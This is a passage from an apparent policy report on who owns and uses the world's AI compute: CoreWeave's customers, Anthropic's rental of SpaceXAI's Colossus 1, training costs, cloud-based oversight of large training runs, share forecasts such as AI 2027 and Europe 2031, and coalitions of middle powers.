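CoreWeave's largest customer provided 67 per cent of its revenue in 2025. Bakshi Finance, an investment website, identifies the customer as Microsoft, which fits the figure for 2024. If Microsoft used the chips in proportion to what it paid, it had about 520,000 of the 781,000 H100e that CoreWeave was running at the end of 2025. That is about an eighth of the 4.2 million H100e owned outside the hyperscalers, Chinese companies and xAI. Microsoft is not one of the leading developers, but Epoch AI notes that it rents out some of its neocloud capacity to its own customers, so part of it may have gone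 to OpenAI and part to ordinary businesses.

The other way is to compare known contracts with the backlog. Meta agreed to pay up to about $14.2 billion in September 2025 and added $21 billion in 2026. Bakshi Finance puts OpenAI's commitments at up to $18.4 billion. These total up to $53.6 billion, or 40 per cent of the September 2026 backlog. Their true share is lower, since CoreWeave has already earned some of the money. But the sum leaves out Anthropic's contract, whose size is undisclosed, and whatever Microsoft passes on to OpenAI. Meta may also use some of its chips to choose advertisements.

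Together the two estimates suggest that leading developers use roughly half of CoreWeave's compute, directly or through Microsoft. CoreWeave may be unusual, because small neoclouds cannot supply clusters large enough for these customers. If neoclouds owned 3 million of the 4.2 million H100e and half of this served leading developers, about 2.7 million H100e would be both owned and used by others. That would be about 13.5 per cent of the world total, down from 21 per cent. Smuggled chips would reduce this share further.

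CoreWeave's other customers include the trading firm Jane Street, the design company Canva, the self-driving company Wayve and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation. In the third quarter of 2026, 46 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue came from customers who each accounted for less than 10 per cent of it. Some of these customers may be leading developers.

### A leading developer as landlord

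Leading developers can also rent compute to each other. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, from its competitor xAI, now SpaceXAI. It also rented part of the larger Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports a price of up to $15 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. By September SpaceX, which had bought xAI, was also renting capacity to Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute.

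Anthropic seems to have paid a high price. If the $15 billion were for Colossus 1 alone, it would come to:

$15 billion ÷ (300,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $5.70 per H100e per hour

Renting an ordinary H100 cost about $2.00 an hour at the time. The real difference in price is smaller because Anthropic also got part of Colossus 2. But at $2.00 an hour, $15 billion would rent about 860,000 H100e for a year, more than SpaceXAI's entire compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium. Anthropic might accept one if the alternative was to wait for another company to build a data centre.

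Colossus 1 made up about half of SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025. The deal moves its 300,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic if compute is counted by user, but changes nothing if it is counted by owner. Either way, the five leading American developers' total stays the same. A model that treats them as one group would therefore not show the deal, even though it greatly changed their relative positions.

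The deal also gives each company some power over the other. Anthropic would have lost the equivalent of a quarter of its end-of-2025 compute if SpaceXAI had refused to renew. SpaceXAI would lose up to $15 billion a year unless it found another tenant or had enough work of its own for the chips.

### Smaller labs and ordinary firms

Mistral is one of the few smaller labs whose compute outsiders can estimate. Its Bruno cluster in France has 13,800 GB300s and was running by July 2026, according to Air Street Press. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the cluster equals about 34,500 H100e. This is more than JUPITER, Europe's largest public research machine, but only 2 per cent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Mistral may have more compute elsewhere, since Fortune lists it as a CoreWeave customer.

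University-linked labs are much smaller again. The Kempner Institute's cluster has about 950 H100e, less than 3 per cent of the capacity of Mistral's Bruno. Both organisations can train language models, but an experiment that takes Mistral a day using all of Bruno would take the Kempner Institute more than a month on its entire cluster.

An ordinary firm can have more compute than either. Jane Street signed a $6 billion agreement with CoreWeave in 2026. If the contract ran for five years at $2.00 per H100e per hour, it would pay for about 68,000 H100e, twice as much as Bruno. Both assumptions are uncertain, and Jane Street is to receive Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, which have different prices. Still, a trading firm can apparently afford compute on the scale of a well-known AI lab. Jane Street is also a part-owner of CoreWeave, having invested $1 billion in it.

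Most firms need far less. Burch and Margulies report that AI start-ups that have passed their first large funding rounds usually want 2 megawatts or more, while hospital groups and universities typically want less than 0.1 megawatts (roughly 90 H100e).

Small customers are also the most exposed to rising prices. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25 per cent in July 2026 and by another 10 per cent later in the quarter, a combined increase of 37.5 per cent. Rents for its older Ampere and Hopper chips, the A100 and H100 generations that smaller users often rely on, rose by 30 to 50 per cent in the same quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). A tenant with a long fixed-price contract would probably not notice until renewal, but a start-up that rents by the month would have to pay the new price or use fewer chips.

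### Training, adapting and running a model

Whether 90 or 34,500 H100e is enough depends on what the holder wants to do. Training a model from scratch takes thousands of times more computation than adapting an existing one. Running a model takes enough chips to hold its weights, and more only if many people use it.

A common rule of thumb gives the computation for training:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

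A token is a word or a piece of one. To make a prediction, a model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token. Training takes about four more operations per weight for each token, to work out how to correct the weight. Running a finished model takes only the first two.

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text requires about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Dean assumes that training runs at 40 per cent of that speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run would take about 184,000 H100-days. Bruno could finish it in five or six days, the Kempner cluster in a little over six months, and two servers with eight H100s each in more than 31 years. These times are for one successful run and exclude the experiments needed to prepare for it.

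Adapting the same model by fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes a 15,000th of the computation, so the two servers could finish in less than a day, though they would need most of their memory. Ordinary training stores about 16 bytes for each weight, including the information needed to update it, which comes to 1.1 terabytes for this model. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so at least 14 are necessary. Researchers can use fewer by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small number of new ones. Other methods need much more compute. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts tasks many times and training rewards its successes.

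Running the model requires about 70 gigabytes of memory if each weight takes one byte. Two H100s are enough, with room for the text the model is working on. A model with a trillion weights needs at least 13 H100s, so it would fit on two servers. A small university department could own that much hardware, but the hardware could serve only a limited number of people at once.

### What open-weight models offer a holder who never trains

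Open-weight models let a firm skip training, the most expensive step in developing a model. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A company with two servers, which could never have trained such a model, may therefore be able to run one nearly as capable as those the leading developers sold four months earlier.

The holder also gains some independence. It can keep its data on its own machines and fine-tune the model without permission. Because nobody can take back a file it has already downloaded, it can also continue to use the model if the developer raises prices or closes. These advantages would be greater if laws slowed the leading developers and let open models catch up.

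But four months is an average for the best open models, and the gap may be larger for the task a holder cares about. Tests of ability also don't measure how many copies a holder can run. An AI company can set thousands of copies to work on a research problem, while a firm with two servers might run a few at a time, so the firm would get less done even if its open model were nearly as capable.

A compute holder that never trains its own models also depends on other developers' decisions to publish theirs. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from large Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Alibaba is one of China's biggest owners of AI compute, so a European company that switches from OpenAI to one of its models still relies on a leading developer. If the main publishers stopped releasing weights and nobody replaced them, the holder's best model would fall another month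 behind each month. Its engineers could fine-tune the model for their own purposes, but they would need far more compute to keep up in general ability.

This weakens the link between how much compute an organization holds and which AI abilities it can use. Estimating who can train a frontier model requires counting large clusters, but estimating who can run one that is a few months old requires including thousands of firms and universities, many with too few chips to appear in any of the ownership data.

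### Cloud companies as checkpoints

Because so many developers rent their compute, cloud companies can help regulators oversee them. A cloud company can identify its customers, report unusually large jobs, and cut off customers who break the rules. Sastry and colleagues include reports on training compute from both cloud companies and developers among their policy options, though the co-authors disagreed about which options were desirable.

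The first step is for cloud companies to check who a customer is, who owns it and what it plans to do before renting it a large cluster. Neoclouds already do some of this because lenders want to know who will pay the rent. But their checks cover only the customer's finances, so a rich customer with dangerous plans would pass.

Resale makes it harder to identify who is using the chips. When Microsoft rents chips from CoreWeave and then rents them to its own customers, CoreWeave may not know who those customers are. Some large neoclouds also sell smaller companies' capacity under their own names. A rule requiring companies to identify users would have to place that duty on the company that deals with the final user, or make each reseller pass the user's identity back to the owner of the chips.

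A cloud company could report a large training run without reading the customer's data. It knows how many chips the customer rented, how fast they are and how long the customer kept them, which is enough to calculate the most computation the customer could have done. If the law set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, about 32,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would reach it in 90 days. The company could report any customer who rented that much computing capacity.

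The customer might be running a popular chatbot instead, so the regulator could use a report of this kind only to decide where to look. The pattern of traffic between the chips could help distinguish the two uses, because thousands of chips constantly exchange updates in a large training run, while a chatbot service can split its work among small groups of chips that exchange little data with each other. The regulator could then ask the customer for an explanation or send an auditor.

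Finally, the cloud company could refuse service. It controls the machines, so it can do this quickly and without the customer's cooperation. A court order or a clause in the contract could protect the company from a claim for damages.

### What limits a cloud company's power

Refusing a large tenant would be very expensive for a neocloud. CoreWeave's largest customer paid it about $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Without that money, and with the same costs, its operating profit of $207 million would have become a loss of almost $900 million, before interest. A tenant that has prepaid for the chips could also demand its money back. The neocloud's lenders might object too, since they lent on the basis of that tenant's contract.

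Neoclouds have more power over their customers when compute is scarce. Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said in November 2026 that the company could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers, according to Gulf News. During such a shortage, a neocloud that turned a customer away could soon find another, though perhaps not one willing to sign for seven years. If supply overtook demand, the neocloud would have to prioritize repaying its debts. Checks would therefore be easier to introduce during a shortage.

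Small customers have much less protection. CoreWeave could drop a start-up that accounted for 0.1 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue with little effect on its business. If cloud companies decided for themselves whom to refuse, they would probably be strictest with small labs and most lenient with the leading developers, whose training runs are the largest. A legal duty that covered every customer above the same threshold would reduce this problem, because a neocloud could tell a major tenant that the law gave the neocloud no choice.

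It would also stop customers from moving to a less careful competitor. Burch and Margulies report that the most popular product is now "bare metal", meaning servers without the cloud company's own software. Customers bring their own programs and can move them fairly easily to another provider that has chips available. If only one neocloud had strict rules, it would lose business, and the work it refused might continue elsewhere.

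A cloud company that rents out bare metal also knows little about what is running on it. The company can measure power and network traffic, but it would have to inspect the customer's machines to learn more. Customers have good reasons to object, because the data might include medical records, and details of a training run could reveal a developer's methods to a cloud company that is also a competitor, as SpaceXAI is to Anthropic. Sastry and colleagues list personal privacy and leaks of commercial secrets among the risks of governing compute, and they recommend research into ways of monitoring work without exposing its contents. Their exemption for small-scale compute would cover most universities and ordinary firms.

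Some developers can train large models without renting chips from a cloud company. Mistral's Bruno could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about 85 days, and Google and Meta own most of the compute they use. A reporting law would therefore have to cover developers as well as cloud companies. It would still not cover a firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, since that firm does no training.

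Customers can also divide their work among providers. A developer that needed 32,000 H100s for 90 days could rent 8,000 from each of four providers, and each would see only a quarter of the threshold. Splitting a single run is technically difficult because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data over long distances. A regulator could set a lower threshold for each provider and add up the reports, as long as all four recorded the customer under the same identity.

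Splitting the work by stage is easier because the chips in the two clouds would never need to communicate. The developer could train a model on one cloud until it was just below the threshold, then copy the weights to a second cloud and continue there. A regulator could require the customer to declare how much computation had already gone into the model, but a file of weights contains no reliable record of this. Unless the first provider had filed a report, the second would have to rely on the customer's declaration.

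## Forecasts of how the shares will change

The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. A company that buys heavily can therefore greatly increase its share in a year or two. Forecasters expect holders outside the leading developers to have much more compute in a few years, but they disagree about whether these holders' share of the total will fall or grow.

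### How a share forecast works

The simplest forecast starts with the leaders' current share and compares the growth of their compute with the growth of the world's:

leaders' share after *t* years = current share × (leaders' yearly growth ÷ world's yearly growth)ᵗ

Actors outside the leading developers hold whatever share of the world's AI compute the leaders don't. If the leaders' compute and the world total both triple every year, the shares stay the same. If the leaders' compute grows faster than the total, the others lose share, though they may still gain chips every year because the total is rising.

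Forecasters usually estimate growth in the world's AI compute from the supply of chips. Dean expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories to produce 1.65 times as many, which together gives annual growth of about 2.25-fold. He thought the main limits would be fast memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins a processor to its memory. Forecasters estimate the leading developers' compute from revenue, spending plans and announced data centres. They subtract this from the world total to get everyone else's compute, so an error in either figure affects the result. If the leaders have 80 per cent, an error of five percentage points in their share changes everyone else's by a quarter.

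Shares change more slowly when the total stock of chips grows more slowly. Suppose a country has 5 per cent of the stock and buys 15 per cent of the new chips. If the stock triples that year, the country's share rises to almost 12 per cent. If the stock grows by only a quarter, the share rises to 7 per cent.

### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean wrote his forecast in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligent systems by the end of 2027. He considered his projections of chip supply and distribution relatively independent of the scenario. He projected that the world's stock would grow from 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 100 million at the end of 2027, a nearly twelvefold increase (tenfold from March 2025).

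The table shows Dean's shares for the two groups of smaller holders, and the amounts of compute they imply.

| Group | Share, end of 2024 | Share, end of 2027 | Amount, end of 2024 (H100e) | Amount, end of 2027 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners in the rest of the US | 18% | 9% | 1.5 million | 9 million |
| Owners in the rest of the world | 9% | 5% | 0.8 million | 5 million |
| Users in the rest of the US | 23% | 11% | 2.0 million | 11 million |
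| Users in the rest of the world | 18% | 11% | 1.5 million | 11 million |

Each share falls by a third to slightly more than half, while each amount of compute grows five- to eightfold. The rest of the world uses about twice as much compute as it owns because many of its companies rent from Microsoft, Amazon and neoclouds.

Dean expected the shares to fall because bigger buyers would "somewhat" crowd out smaller ones, which also have slightly weaker economic incentives to expand. He expected the largest AI developers to earn tens of billions of dollars a year from their models, which would justify enormous chip purchases by the companies that supply their compute. Memory and packaging limit how many chips factories can make, so these purchases would leave fewer chips for everyone else.

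His cost figures show that small owners would struggle to keep their share of new compute. The full cost of one H100e falls from $40,000 in 2024 to $15,000 in 2027, so the same budget buys 2.7 times as much compute. But yearly production rises twelvefold, from 5 million to 60 million H100e. To keep the same share, a buyer would have to spend about 4.5 times as much in 2027 as in 2024. A university with a fixed budget could buy much more compute and still see its share fall by more than three-quarters.

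The largest owners may also pay less for each unit of compute. Dean estimated that Google spent about $22,000 per H100e in 2024, while Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI spent between $36,000 and $39,000. Google saved money by using its own TPUs. A small cloud company can't do the same, because designing a chip is worthwhile only for a company that will use it in large numbers.

### How the forecast has held up

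Dean's forecast of the world total was close. He projected 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million by then. Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies that it was less than 7 million at the start of the year. By that estimate, Dean's starting figure of 8.5 million was too high and the growth he expected was too low, and these errors partly cancelled out.

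Dean was also close on the leading developer, which he expected to use about 9 per cent of 18 million H100e, or 1.6 million, in late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million. The five leading American developers had 21 per cent of the stock at the end of 2024, according to Dean, and 31 per cent of chips sold a year later, according to Epoch AI. A rise of this size fits the forecast, though the two sources may define the labs' work differently.

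The projected rise in use depends partly on what Google and Meta do with chips they already own. Dean assumed that each used about 30 per cent of its compute to develop advanced AI in 2024, and that Google would raise this to 90 per cent and Meta to 80 per cent by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's rough guess for each company at the end of 2025 is about half. That is consistent with Dean's projection, but the last part of the increase may be harder, because it would leave very little compute for advertising, search and Google's cloud customers.

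The forecast for other owners is harder to check because Dean includes Oracle in the rest of the United States, while Epoch AI counts it among the five hyperscalers that own 71 per cent. Oracle probably owned about 5 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Adding this to the 21 per cent held by owners other than the hyperscalers, Chinese companies and xAI gives about 26 per cent. Dean forecast that the share of his two groups would fall from 27 per cent at the end of 2024 to 14 per cent at the end of 2027. At a steady rate, it would have fallen to about 23 per cent by the end of 2025.

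Smaller owners may therefore be losing share more slowly than Dean expected. This is not certain, because the three-point difference is smaller than the uncertainty about smuggled chips alone. The hyperscalers' gains since early 2024 support Dean's expectation that smaller owners would lose share, although that trend may since have reversed.

Dean's clearest error was his forecast for xAI. He projected that it would add 1.3 million H100e in 2025, but it owned only about 550,000 at the end of the year. He also assumed that xAI would use all the compute it owned, but in 2026 it rented a large part of it to Anthropic.

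Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged that compute growth was "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run. They estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions overall was at about 65 per cent of the expected speed, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. They were grading their own scenario. Compute growth could also be on pace even if the shares were not changing as predicted.

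### How fast the leaders could use up the rest

In May 2026 Epoch AI asked how long OpenAI and Anthropic could keep growing faster than the industry that supplies them. It estimated that the two companies used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had quadrupled that year while the world's had tripled. If both rates continued, a starting share of 20 per cent would grow as follows:

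share after five years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)⁵ ≈ 84%

The share would double in about 2.4 years and reach 100 per cent in 5.6 years. Epoch AI rounds these results to a doubling in 2.5 years and a share of about 80 per cent after five. The five leading American developers together used about 38 per cent of running compute at the end of 2025, and at the same rates they would use all of it in less than three and a half years.

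A slightly smaller difference in growth changes the result greatly. The table assumes that the world's compute triples every year and that the two companies start with 20 per cent of it.

| Yearly growth of the two companies' compute | Time for their share to double | Their share after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.4 years | 84% |
| 3.5-fold | 4.5 years | 43% |
| 3.2-fold | 10.7 years | 28% |
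| 3-fold | Never | 20% |

One or two years of data cannot show which row is right. Epoch AI calls the calculation naive and says there is too little evidence for a stable trend. OpenAI's own plans suggest a smaller difference. OpenAI forecast that its data centres would reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts as an illustration, which would mean growth of 2.5-fold a year from 1.9 gigawatts. If better chips raise that growth rate by a third, as they did in 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year. A 20 per cent share growing at that rate would reach 34 per cent after five years if the world's compute kept tripling every year.

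In the fourfold case, other users would hardly notice at first, because their compute would grow 2.75-fold in the first year, almost as fast as the world's. By the fifth year it would grow only 1.3-fold, and in the sixth it would start to shrink. A government that waited until its researchers had trouble finding chips might therefore have little time left to reserve any.

### Money, chips and power

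If the world's compute tripled every year for five years, it would grow from 16 million H100e to almost 4 billion. Even at Dean's 2027 cost of $15,000 each, they would cost about $58 trillion, roughly half of the world's annual economic output. Growth must slow well before then unless chips become far cheaper or AI greatly enlarges the economy.

Epoch AI expected total capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1 per cent of world output. This spending already uses most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. The leading developers can increase their compute faster than chip production grows as long as they can take compute from other users. Epoch AI calculates that once they use nearly all AI compute, quadrupling their compute each year would require the world's AI spending to more than double each year.

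Chip supply may tighten too. Dean expected the production of processors themselves to become a limit after 2027, slowing growth in the number of chips from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If efficiency kept improving at the same rate, yearly production of compute would grow about 1.7-fold instead of 2.25-fold. An older analysis, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, concluded that electric power would probably restrict the largest training runs before chip manufacturing did.

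Only some of these limits would help smaller holders. If investors lost confidence in OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies would buy less and leave more chips for everyone else. A shortage of memory or packaging might do the opposite, because the richest buyers could outbid the others. This seems to have begun by May 2026, when Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30 per cent that year. Epoch thought demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. Anthropic could afford to pay more because its annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. Even a long contract may not keep chips with a smaller user, because a leading developer can offer to buy out the contract.

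### Europe's share in two possible futures

*Europe 2031* forecasts where data centres will be and measures them in gigawatts. An earlier draft began with then-unpublished projections from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. According to the draft, these put 87 per cent of the world's AI compute in the United States in 2026, 11 per cent in China and about 2 per cent everywhere else. By the end of the decade, the United States would have 84 per cent and China nearly 16 per cent, leaving almost nothing for other countries. These figures are second-hand, and the published version omits the comparison.

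Europe 2031 accepts the Chinese figure but rejects the idea that nearly all other compute would be American. Its main evidence is a list of existing and announced AI data centres in Europe of at least 10 megawatts. It puts Europe's current share at about 5 per cent, or 1.5 of the 30 gigawatts that existed worldwide at the start of 2026. A 2 per cent share for all countries outside the United States and China combined would be only 0.6 gigawatts. The European figure could be somewhat high. The list reaches about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and if the world total grows 2.2-fold that year, as Europe 2031 suggests it is now doing, Europe's share would fall to about 3 per cent.

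In the default branch, Europe's share rises to 8 per cent in 2028, then falls to just over 5 per cent in 2031, or almost 21 of 373 gigawatts. In 2031, the United States would have a little under 70 per cent, China 15 per cent, and all other countries about 11 per cent.

A few large projects can change the European forecast. The draft gave Europe 17.5 gigawatts in 2031, with 24 per cent of it in France. The published version gives Europe 21 gigawatts, with 37 per cent in France. France's capacity is therefore about 3.6 gigawatts higher, enough to account for the whole increase in the European total. The forecast assumes that developers will complete most announced projects, but acknowledges that some may never be built and that others may still be secret.

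The world total is just as uncertain. The AI Futures Project's newer estimate, according to the draft, is 300 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030, down from 435 in its 2025 forecast. McKinsey (2026) expects demand for data centres of every kind to reach about 220 gigawatts that year, within a range of 170 to 300, and AI to account for about 70 per cent. Its central estimate implies about 154 gigawatts for AI, roughly half the AI Futures Project's figure. If Europe completed its 21 gigawatts and the world total were 154, Europe's share would be almost 14 per cent. But if demand were that weak, developers would probably cancel some European projects too, so the share would be lower.

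In the ambitious branch, Europe decides in 2026 to aim for 15 per cent of the world's AI compute by 2031. That would take about 56 gigawatts, 35 more than in the default branch. Most of the increase would come from the United States, whose share would fall by about nine percentage points, while China's would fall by about one and a half. Under the scenario's assumptions, chip factories are already working close to full capacity, so a European data centre would redirect chips without adding to the world total.

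The timetable makes this target especially difficult. Large data centres take years to build, so most of the extra capacity would open in 2030 and 2031, when world growth is expected to have slowed sharply. If the world total grows from 300 to 373 gigawatts in 2031, Europe's extra 35 gigawatts would equal almost half of that year's increase. An earlier start would make the target much easier to reach, because new capacity would make up a larger part of the world's stock.

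Frederike objects in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* that the 15 per cent target sounds modest but requires an unprecedented construction programme and depends on an assumption about demand. The objection matters most for a government that pays for the buildings. If demand for AI compute falls short of the forecast, Europe could reach 15 per cent of the smaller total with far fewer data centres, and those it had built to meet the forecast might stand partly empty.

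### Why the figures for the rest of the world differ

The 2 per cent in the draft and the 5 to 9 per cent in *AI 2027* may describe nearly the same chips in different ways. Dean sorts compute by the companies that own it. In his forecast for the end of 2027, American owners have 87 per cent, China's four big companies have 8 per cent and the rest of the world has 5 per cent. The draft also puts the United States' share at 87 per cent, but for 2026.

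Dean also believed that Chinese users had about half of the compute in his "rest of the world" group in 2024, because much of it was in Malaysia and Singapore. If half of the 5 per cent is moved to China, the result is close to the draft's figures:

- United States: 87 per cent
- China: 8 + 2.5 = 10.5 per cent
- Everyone else: 2.5 per cent

This match could be a coincidence, since the two sets of figures are for different years and the newer one may measure power instead of processing rate. But it suggests an explanation for the disagreement with *Europe 2031*, which counts data centres in Europe regardless of who owns them. A Microsoft site in Sweden would count towards the American share in Dean's ownership list and the European share in *Europe 2031*.

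The scenario calls France, Norway and Germany the largest "compute owners" in Europe, which obscures the difference between hosting compute and owning it. The scenario's ambitious branch relies partly on attracting American AI companies, so Europe could host 15 per cent of the world's compute while European companies and governments owned a much smaller share. American developers might be among the main users.

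### What could spread compute more widely

Large projects outside the United States and China could raise the share of other host countries. *Europe 2031* lists gigawatt-scale projects announced in the United Arab Emirates and India (5 gigawatts each), South Korea (4), Canada (3.6), Saudi Arabia (3.5) and Brazil (2.5). Together they total almost 24 gigawatts, or about 6 per cent of the projected total for 2031. Even if every announced site opened, these and other countries would need about 17 gigawatts more to reach the forecast of 11 per cent. *Europe 2031* expects many smaller sites in places such as Japan, Malaysia and Australia, but acknowledges that the largest projects are riskier there than in the United States or Europe.

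The consultancy Deloitte is more optimistic, predicting that companies outside the United States and China will manage about 20 per cent of AI compute by 2030, up from 10 per cent. It cites Nvidia's expectation that sales to sovereign projects would double to $20 billion in 2025. Nvidia's total AI sales have grown about 70 per cent a year. If both rates continued, sovereign projects' share of Nvidia's sales would double in a little over four years, so the prediction is at least possible. But governments would have to keep doubling their support every year, and American developers would use some of the chips.

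Governments may now have a stronger reason to pay for their own compute. AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government pushed Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most capable models, Fable and Mythos 5. A country with its own chips could not have run those models without Anthropic's weights, but it could have run an open-weight model without depending on an American data centre.

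Shortages of suitable American sites could also send chips abroad. Dean projected that AI would need about 50 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2027. He expected the country's generating capacity to grow by only about 70 gigawatts, from 1,280 to 1,350. AI would therefore take more than half of the increase and would have to compete with homes, factories and electric cars for the rest.

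Delay is expensive for a data-centre company. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* uses a financial model of where companies build that includes construction costs, running costs, revenue, taxes and the time a site takes to open. CoreWeave earns about $9.2 million a year from each active megawatt. At that rate, opening a one-gigawatt site six months earlier would bring in about $4.6 billion, so a country with higher electricity prices could win the project if it connected the site sooner. Europe has some old industrial areas with large grid connections, but *Europe 2031* says it is unclear whether European sites would be faster overall.

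New labs could widen the group of large users even if the same companies owned the chips. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, has agreed with Nvidia to install at least 1 gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, with a target of early 2027. That would be more than half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but only about 1.6 per cent of Dean's world total for the end of 2027. Most new labs will probably have much less. FutureSearch's middle estimate for Discovery Loop, a lab founded in August 2026, is 0.21 gigawatts in its 2028 forecast, though this is largely a guess about how much money the lab can raise.

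Cheaper chips would help the smallest holders most in absolute terms, because some could buy a useful machine for the first time. At Dean's prices, a department with $1 million could have bought 25 H100e in 2024 and could buy about 67 in 2027, enough to run several copies of a large open-weight model. The leading developers would pay less too, so the department's share would rise only if small buyers increased their spending faster than large ones or if the leaders sold their older chips. In 2026 the leaders had little reason to sell, because even old chips were becoming more expensive to rent.

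## Coalitions of countries with small shares

A small country can do little by itself when richer buyers outbid it for chips. Several together could buy chips, share data centres, train a model, or agree on common terms for American companies that want their land, power and customers. Most proposals for such coalitions concern "middle powers", countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea that have money and capable governments but too little compute to build frontier AI alone.

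### What countries could do together

EuroHPC's 39 participating countries already buy machines jointly and share a budget of €8.2 billion, according to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*. A large joint order might win a discount like the 5 to 10 per cent that Epoch AI assumes for hyperscalers, and during a shortage a firm delivery date could be worth more than the discount. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also proposes joint stockpiles of chips in case the United States restricts exports. But stockpiled chips age quickly. If new chips become 1.35 times as efficient each year, as Dean expected, a chip stored for three years would be about 40 per cent as efficient as a new one. It would be cheaper to use the chips and agree in advance who gets them in an emergency.

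Countries can also share machines they already have. Canada joined EuroHPC in October 2026, so its researchers and companies can now apply for time on JUPITER, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. Canada's own highest-ranked machine is 95th in the Top500. The country plans to spend C$890 million on a public AI supercomputer, which it may add to the European network, but it has not yet chosen an organisation to lead the project. Sharing gives Canadians access to a machine they could not afford alone, but it adds no computing time, so the hours Canadian teams use on JUPITER are no longer available to European teams.

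Countries could form a joint developer to train a model that no foreign government could withdraw. Brookings suggests that they share the large training runs, while each member's companies and universities build their own applications on the resulting model.

The last option is for countries to bargain jointly with foreign companies. A host government can require a cloud company to work with local partners, keep certain data in the country and pay tax. But companies can seek better terms by making host countries compete. India offers foreign data-centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which the Carnegie Endowment estimates could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars. If other countries matched it, they would all lose revenue and none would gain an advantage. A common minimum tax would prevent this.

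Governments are also large customers. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, according to Brookings, though AI could account for only a small part of that. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) advises countries to offer AI companies specialised capabilities in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute.

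### The Carnegie plan for an American-led coalition

The most detailed case for a coalition is the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (8 June 2026), by Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy. The paper begins with why companies build data centres where they do. Its model estimates the value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt site, equipped with Nvidia GB200 chips, over twelve years in each of ten countries. The model subtracts the cost of chips, construction, electricity, staff and taxes from the revenue, assuming that a chip initially earns $10 an hour and is in use 70 per cent of the time. It discounts future income by 6 per cent a year and adds an estimate of the site's value at the end of the period. By this calculation, an American site is worth about $10 billion.

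The researchers then change one assumption at a time.

| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20 per cent tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60 per cent of it | $172 million |

Cheap land and labour make little difference because chips and other computing equipment account for about 80 per cent of the initial cost, and their price is similar everywhere. A delay, however, postpones all the revenue. The researchers estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE therefore ranks first, about 3.5 per cent ahead of the United States, and Germany ranks last. A one-year delay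 would drop the United States from second to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

These rankings are fragile. The timelines are the researchers' own judgements, based on a limited number of finished and announced projects, and exclude the time needed to find land and get planning permission. The main ranking also does not account for the war in the Gulf. In the researchers' scenario of a long conflict, the UAE falls to sixth, 7.8 per cent behind the United States.

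The revenue assumption may also be too high. In the model, a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, while CoreWeave earns about $77 million from the same amount of power. Older chips and discounts for long contracts probably explain part of the difference. If the true figure is closer to CoreWeave's, a delay costs less than the model estimates, and the price of electricity matters more in comparison.

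The paper advises governments to shorten delays and avoid subsidising an industry that is already profitable. They could create a fast lane for projects that use clean power or pay for grid improvements. They could also charge for places in the grid-connection queue, since industry insiders say developers drop two-thirds of data-centre requests when they have to pay. Governments could also connect sites sooner if the operators agree to use less power at peak times. The International Energy Agency estimates that the American and EU grids could take another 110 gigawatts of data centres if the sites cut their demand just 1 per cent of the time.

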